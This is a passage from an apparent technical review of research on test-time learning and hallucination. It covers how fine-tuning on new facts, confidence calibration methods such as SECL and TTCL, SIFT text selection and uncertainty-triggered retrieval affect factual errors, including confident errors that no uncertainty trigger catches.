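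Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model invent others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of answers that were new to the models. The models learned the new answers much more slowly than those that matched what they already knew. As they learned the new answers, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Stopping training early would avoid much of this increase, but the model would not learn most of the new facts.

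Later work offers several explanations. Kang and colleagues' blind-guess account implies that training a model to name a mayor it doesn't know may teach it to name other mayors it doesn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the name of one town's mayor might then give that name for another town. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones suggests a third explanation. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model.

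All this evidence comes from fine-tuning before deployment. Updates during use usually involve fewer steps, and many systems discard them afterwards, so the increase could be smaller. But it could be larger if the model trains on a single fact many times, as in Saka's experiments, or on unchecked answers.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether updating a model's weights during use makes it hallucinate more or less. Research on test-time training mostly reports loss, retrieval and accuracy, and Ouyang and colleagues leave factuality to future work. Saka's fact tests come close to measuring hallucination because they record both the new answer and the old one. After Qwen3-4B had learned 30 altered facts, it gave the new answer to 23% of rephrased questions and the old answer to 7%. The other 70% of its responses contained neither, compared with 80% before training. Saka did not sort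 these responses into invented answers, vague ones and refusals, so the figures cannot show whether hallucination rose or fell.

Atmakuru and Goyal's study of false statements that reinforcement learning accidentally rewards provides the closest before-and-after measurement. Recall of these statements rose by an average of 5.66 points when the models were first taught the contents of new stories and then trained to answer questions about them, compared with 4.01 points on general trivia. The experiment took place during post-training and used rewards based on known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about learning during use. But TTRL also rewards a whole response for its final answer, so it could reinforce false statements in the reasoning even when the majority answer is correct.

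## Using uncertainty to decide when to learn

Updating a model on every question takes a lot of computation, and each update can damage something the model does well. Many questions need no update because the model already answers them correctly. Several systems therefore train the model or look something up only when its estimated uncertainty is high. This works only if high uncertainty identifies the wrong answers and the training or lookup then corrects them.

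### Correcting stated confidence

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduced SECL, which updates a model's weights to bring its stated confidence closer to P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

A detector first looks for a change in the questions. It tracks the entropy H of the model's output and keeps a running sum of how far this exceeds its average, less a small allowance:

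m_t = Σ (H_s − H̄_t − 0.05),

where H̄_t is the average so far. The alarm goes off when the sum has risen more than 3 above its lowest value. Suppose entropy has averaged 0.5 and a new kind of question raises it to 0.8. Each question then adds about 0.25, so the alarm goes off after 13 questions. This starts a burst of 50 questions on which SECL can train the model.

During the burst, the original frozen model judges its answer alongside several alternatives, usually four. The self-check score of answer a is

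s(a) = P(True|a)^(1/τ) / Σ P(True|a_k)^(1/τ),

where the sum covers all the candidates and τ is a constant chosen for each model. Dividing by the sum corrects for the model's tendency to approve any answer it sees. Suppose it gives 1931 a P(True) of 0.9 as the bakery's opening year, but gives four other years 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With τ = 1, the score for 1931 is 0.9/3.0 = 0.30. (This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The version in its main text could not produce the high scores found in the results.)

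SECL then moves the stated confidence c a small step toward the self-check score:

target = c + 0.5 · clip(s − c, −0.15, 0.15).

If the model's stated confidence is 0.95 and its self-check score is 0.30, the gap is −0.65. The cap limits this to −0.15. Adding half of that, −0.075, to the stated confidence gives a target of 0.875. A LoRA update on about 0.02% of the model's weights or less then reduces the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. Small steps limit the harm from a single bad self-check. SECL skips questions where the two scores are already close, and it keeps the LoRA weights from one question to the next.

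Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each on school mathematics, exam subjects, school science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE | Questions used for training | AUROC | ECE, subjects in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 26% | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 13% | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 6% | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.149 |
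| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 8% | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.173 |

The calibration error fell by 56% to 78%. Averaged over the stream, SECL used the computation of 1.8 to 4.6 ordinary model runs per question, compared with six for running the self-check on every question.

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, because SECL corrects confidence but does not add knowledge. A model that dates the bakery to 1931 will still do so after the update, but with less confidence. The update also made three of the four models slightly worse at ranking wrong answers below right ones. The self-check had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72, so a developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers would do better to use the self-check directly.

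The gains also depend on the conditions. Reversing the order of the subjects cut the improvement for Llama 3.1-8B from 63% to 16%. On a stream of 4,000 questions, SECL raised Phi's calibration error from 0.192 to 0.259. For a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-check was no better calibrated than the stated confidence, so it gave SECL no useful training signal. Hedna and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled answers, but for each model they used the value of τ with the lowest ECE in their comparison. Calculating ECE requires the correct answers, so a developer without them might choose a worse value.

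### Learning confidence from agreement

SECL depends heavily on the self-check. When Hedna and colleagues replaced it with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, training raised Llama 3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.432. They attribute this to agreement being an overconfident signal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agreement had a calibration error of only 0.093.

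*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) had much better results using agreement among a model's answers. It samples 32 answers to each question and rewards the most common one, as test-time reinforcement learning does. It also rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the share of samples that gave the same answer. If 16 of the 32 answers are 1931, the target confidence for 1931 is 50%. The reward for agreement changes only the reasoning and the answer, while the reward for confidence changes only the tokens that state it.

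Training a model on its own majority answers makes it more consistent, which would raise the confidence targets. To slow this loop, TTCL stores the answer shares from before training and moves them only 1% of the way toward the new shares after each pass. If the answer 1931 starts with a 70% share and training raises it to 90%, the stored share rises only to 70.2%. This limits the model's confidence in a false year, but the majority reward still trains the model to give that answer.

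TTCL has no uncertainty trigger. It trains on every question in the target set, using 32 full answers to each, so it takes far more computation than SECL. The table compares its effects on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts and AMC's competition mathematics problems.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | AMC accuracy | AMC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 2.4% | 0.91 → 0.08 | 59% → 78% | 0.38 → 0.09 |
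| Qwen3-8B | 2.2% → 3.5% | 0.91 → 0.35 | 63% → 81% | 0.34 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% → 5.8% | 0.81 → 0.22 | 22% → 41% | 0.61 → 0.13 |

On mathematics, the models gained 18 to 19 points because they could often reach the right answer and training made them give it more consistently. On SimpleQA, they still got at least 94% of the questions wrong. They mainly learned to state low confidence, which is useful to a reader but doesn't supply the facts.

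TTCL also helped when the kind of question changed. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' confidence reward. Its calibration error was then 0.08 on AMC but 0.73 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training with TTCL on the factual questions, without their answers, reduced the error on them to 0.29. This is good evidence that a model can adapt its confidence to a new domain. However, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same questions, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated it would be on new ones.

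### Choosing texts that reduce uncertainty

Uncertainty can also guide the choice of training material. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIFT, a method that improves on Hardt and Sun's approach of fine-tuning a model on texts similar to the prompt. The most similar texts often repeat one another. In one example, a user asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has, and the two closest texts both concern his age. SIFT picks one text about his age and one about his children.

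SIFT measures the uncertainty that remains about a prompt x after training on a set of texts X as

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k_Xᵀ(K_X + λI)⁻¹k_X,

where k is the similarity between two embeddings, k_X lists the similarities between the prompt and the chosen texts, K_X holds the similarities among those texts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant, set to 0.01 in the main tests. At each step SIFT adds the text that lowers σ² most. The value starts at 1 for every prompt. Choosing a text with a similarity of 0.7 to the prompt lowers it to 0.51, and adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.51. If SIFT instead adds a text with a similarity of 0.6 to the prompt and none to the first text, σ² drops to 0.16.

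The model then takes one gradient step on each of 50 chosen texts. On the Pile, a varied collection of texts, this lowered the loss of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by 26.5%, compared with 21.7% when it trained on the 50 nearest texts. Training 50 times on the single nearest text raised the loss by a third. Selecting the texts adds little computation to an ordinary similarity search, so most of the extra computation goes into the gradient steps.

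Hübotter and colleagues also use σ to decide when to stop training. They stop before step n if σ exceeds 1/(αn), where α sets how much improvement each step must bring. With α = 0.1, for example, training stops before step 20 if σ is still above 0.5. The correlation between σ and the remaining loss was about 0.4, so σ is a useful but rough guide.

Because σ comes from the similarity of texts, SIFT can still train a model that gives a confident wrong answer. But a page with the wrong opening year lowers σ as much as an equally similar page with the right one. If the collection contains nothing about the bakery, further training cannot reduce σ below a certain level. The experiments measured next-token prediction, which can improve without the model remembering any fact, as Saka's tests showed.

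### Training only on uncertain cases

An agent that uses software tools must decide which function to call. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's two highest scores for the available functions, after scaling all the scores to add up to 1. If the best function scores 0.60 and the second-best 0.25, the gap is 0.35. When the gap is below a threshold, usually 0.95, the model writes a similar request with an answer, trains LoRA weights on that one example, and then handles the original request. The system restores the old weights afterwards.

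On four tests of tool use, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 54.7% to 60.1%. When GPT-5-mini wrote the examples instead, accuracy reached 61.1%. The extra cost is one generated example and one short training run for each flagged request. Results for 294 requests from one of the tests, SealTool, show how the threshold affects the outcome:

| Requests that trigger training | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Accuracy |
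|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.4% |
| 17% | 42% | 9% | 68.1% |
| 65% | 96% | 53% | 72.4% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |

At the usual threshold, the trigger caught 96% of the errors, but the number of errors fell by only 18%, compared with 21% when the model trained on every request. A better detector could therefore save some computation but would barely improve accuracy, because one self-written example often fails to correct the error. The exact figures are uncertain because accuracy without training varied by about 2.4 points between runs.

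Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the training brings out knowledge the model already has but doesn't use well. They acknowledge that it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as a newly introduced medical concept, and recommend retrieval for those cases.

### Retrieving only when in doubt

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but each search takes time and may return a misleading page. Adaptive retrieval searches only when a signal suggests that the model needs help. FLARE searches when the probability of a token drops below a threshold, then rewrites the passage with the new information. Rowen compares the model's answers in English and Chinese and searches if they disagree.

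*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 such methods using Llama 3.1-8B and a keyword search of Wikipedia. One of the simplest methods decides whether to retrieve based on the highest entropy of any token in the model's first answer. The table shows the accuracy of this method, of never retrieving and of always retrieving on 500 questions from each set.

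| Question set | Never search | Always search | Search on high entropy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |

The trigger was most useful on TriviaQA, where the model already knew most of the answers and constant searching lowered its accuracy. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the model searched almost every time, so the trigger saved nothing. More elaborate methods sometimes did better but used much more computation. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN, a refinement of FLARE, reached 66.6% with about two searches and four model calls per question, and Rowen reached 65.6% with at least 28 model calls. Most of the elaborate methods were close to chance at predicting whether the model knew the answer.

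A model that searches only when its confidence is low can skip many searches, but it also misses many questions where a search would help. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B gained 17.8 points of accuracy when it always searched and 9.1 points when it searched for only the 25% of questions on which it was least confident. The rest of the gain was in questions where its confidence was too high to trigger a search. After supervised fine-tuning, the model achieved 95% of the full gain by searching for 58% of the questions. Confidence was a worse guide to when to search after reinforcement learning, which had pushed the confidence scores toward the extremes.

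### Errors that trigger nothing

If a frozen model still gives the old mayor's name with 98% confidence after an election, none of the triggers based on its own uncertainty will start a search or an update. SECL's detector won't respond either, because the election doesn't change the entropy of the model's output. The detector's running sum grows only when entropy is above average, so even many new questions would not trigger it if the model answered them with false certainty. Post-training appears to make such confident errors more common.

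An example with invented figures shows how detection and repair combine. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong because it lacks a fact or has an outdated one. A detector catches half of these errors, and learning or retrieval repairs 60% of those caught, which removes 60 errors, or 30%. The detector also flags 20% of the 800 correct answers, and the system changes 5% of those 160 answers to wrong ones, which adds 8 errors. The net reduction is 52 errors, or 26%.

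In general, the share of errors removed is

d·r − f·h·(1 − e)/e,

where d is the share of errors detected, r the share of those repaired, f the share of right answers flagged, h the share of those spoiled, and e the original error rate. With the same false alarms, perfect repair would raise the net reduction to 46%, and perfect detection would raise it to 56%. But if most of the errors are confident and the detector catches only 10% of them, the system repairs 12 errors and causes 8, a net reduction of 2%.

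In the experiments that acted on every question, no error could escape detection. Always searching reduced the number of errors by about 17% on SQuAD and HotpotQA and 9% on Natural Questions, but increased it by 7% on TriviaQA. Training on every SealTool request reduced it by 21%. These results indicate that the systems were limited more by their ability to correct errors than by their ability to detect them. The figures are net changes, so searching and training may have corrected more errors than they show while also making some right answers wrong.

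This conclusion applies to small models with a simple search engine or self-written training examples. If a search reliably finds the town hall's current page and the model reads it correctly, nearly all the remaining errors will occur when the model doesn't search, so further gains will depend on better detecting when a search is needed. For questions about who holds an office, a developer could avoid the problem by having the model always search, however confident it is.

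### Triggers from outside the model

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a method that triggers retrieval based on a search of the pretraining text rather than the model's uncertainty. If the names in an answer never occur together in that text, the model probably had no basis for connecting them, so the system retrieves a document even if the model is confident. The main tests used OLMo-2, a family of models whose four trillion tokens of training text are public. Counts from this text also worked for other models as a substitute for counts from their own training text.

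Such a check could catch an invented link between an unknown baker and a village. It is less suited to catching false associations and outdated facts, because Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts, as do the town and its former mayor.

A separate classifier can also trigger an update. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) score each new section of a story for bias and train LoRA weights on safe examples when the score exceeds a threshold. The trigger works even if the model is certain of every word, but it detects only the fault the classifier measures. To catch false statements in the same way, a developer would need a classifier with access to the correct facts.

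Outside feedback can reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, a resident might report that the mayor has changed when the model is 98% confident in the old name. In the illustrative calculation, if feedback caught 30% of the errors the detector missed, the share of errors detected would rise from 50% to 65%, and the share removed, before accounting for false alarms, would rise from 30% to 39%. Feedback that includes the correct name also makes the error easier to correct.

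Experts can supplement such reports by checking a random sample of answers, which catches confident and hesitant errors at the same rate. If 5% of a town service's answers give the old mayor's name, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Both methods catch the error only after users have received it, so the first people to ask after an election will get the wrong name.
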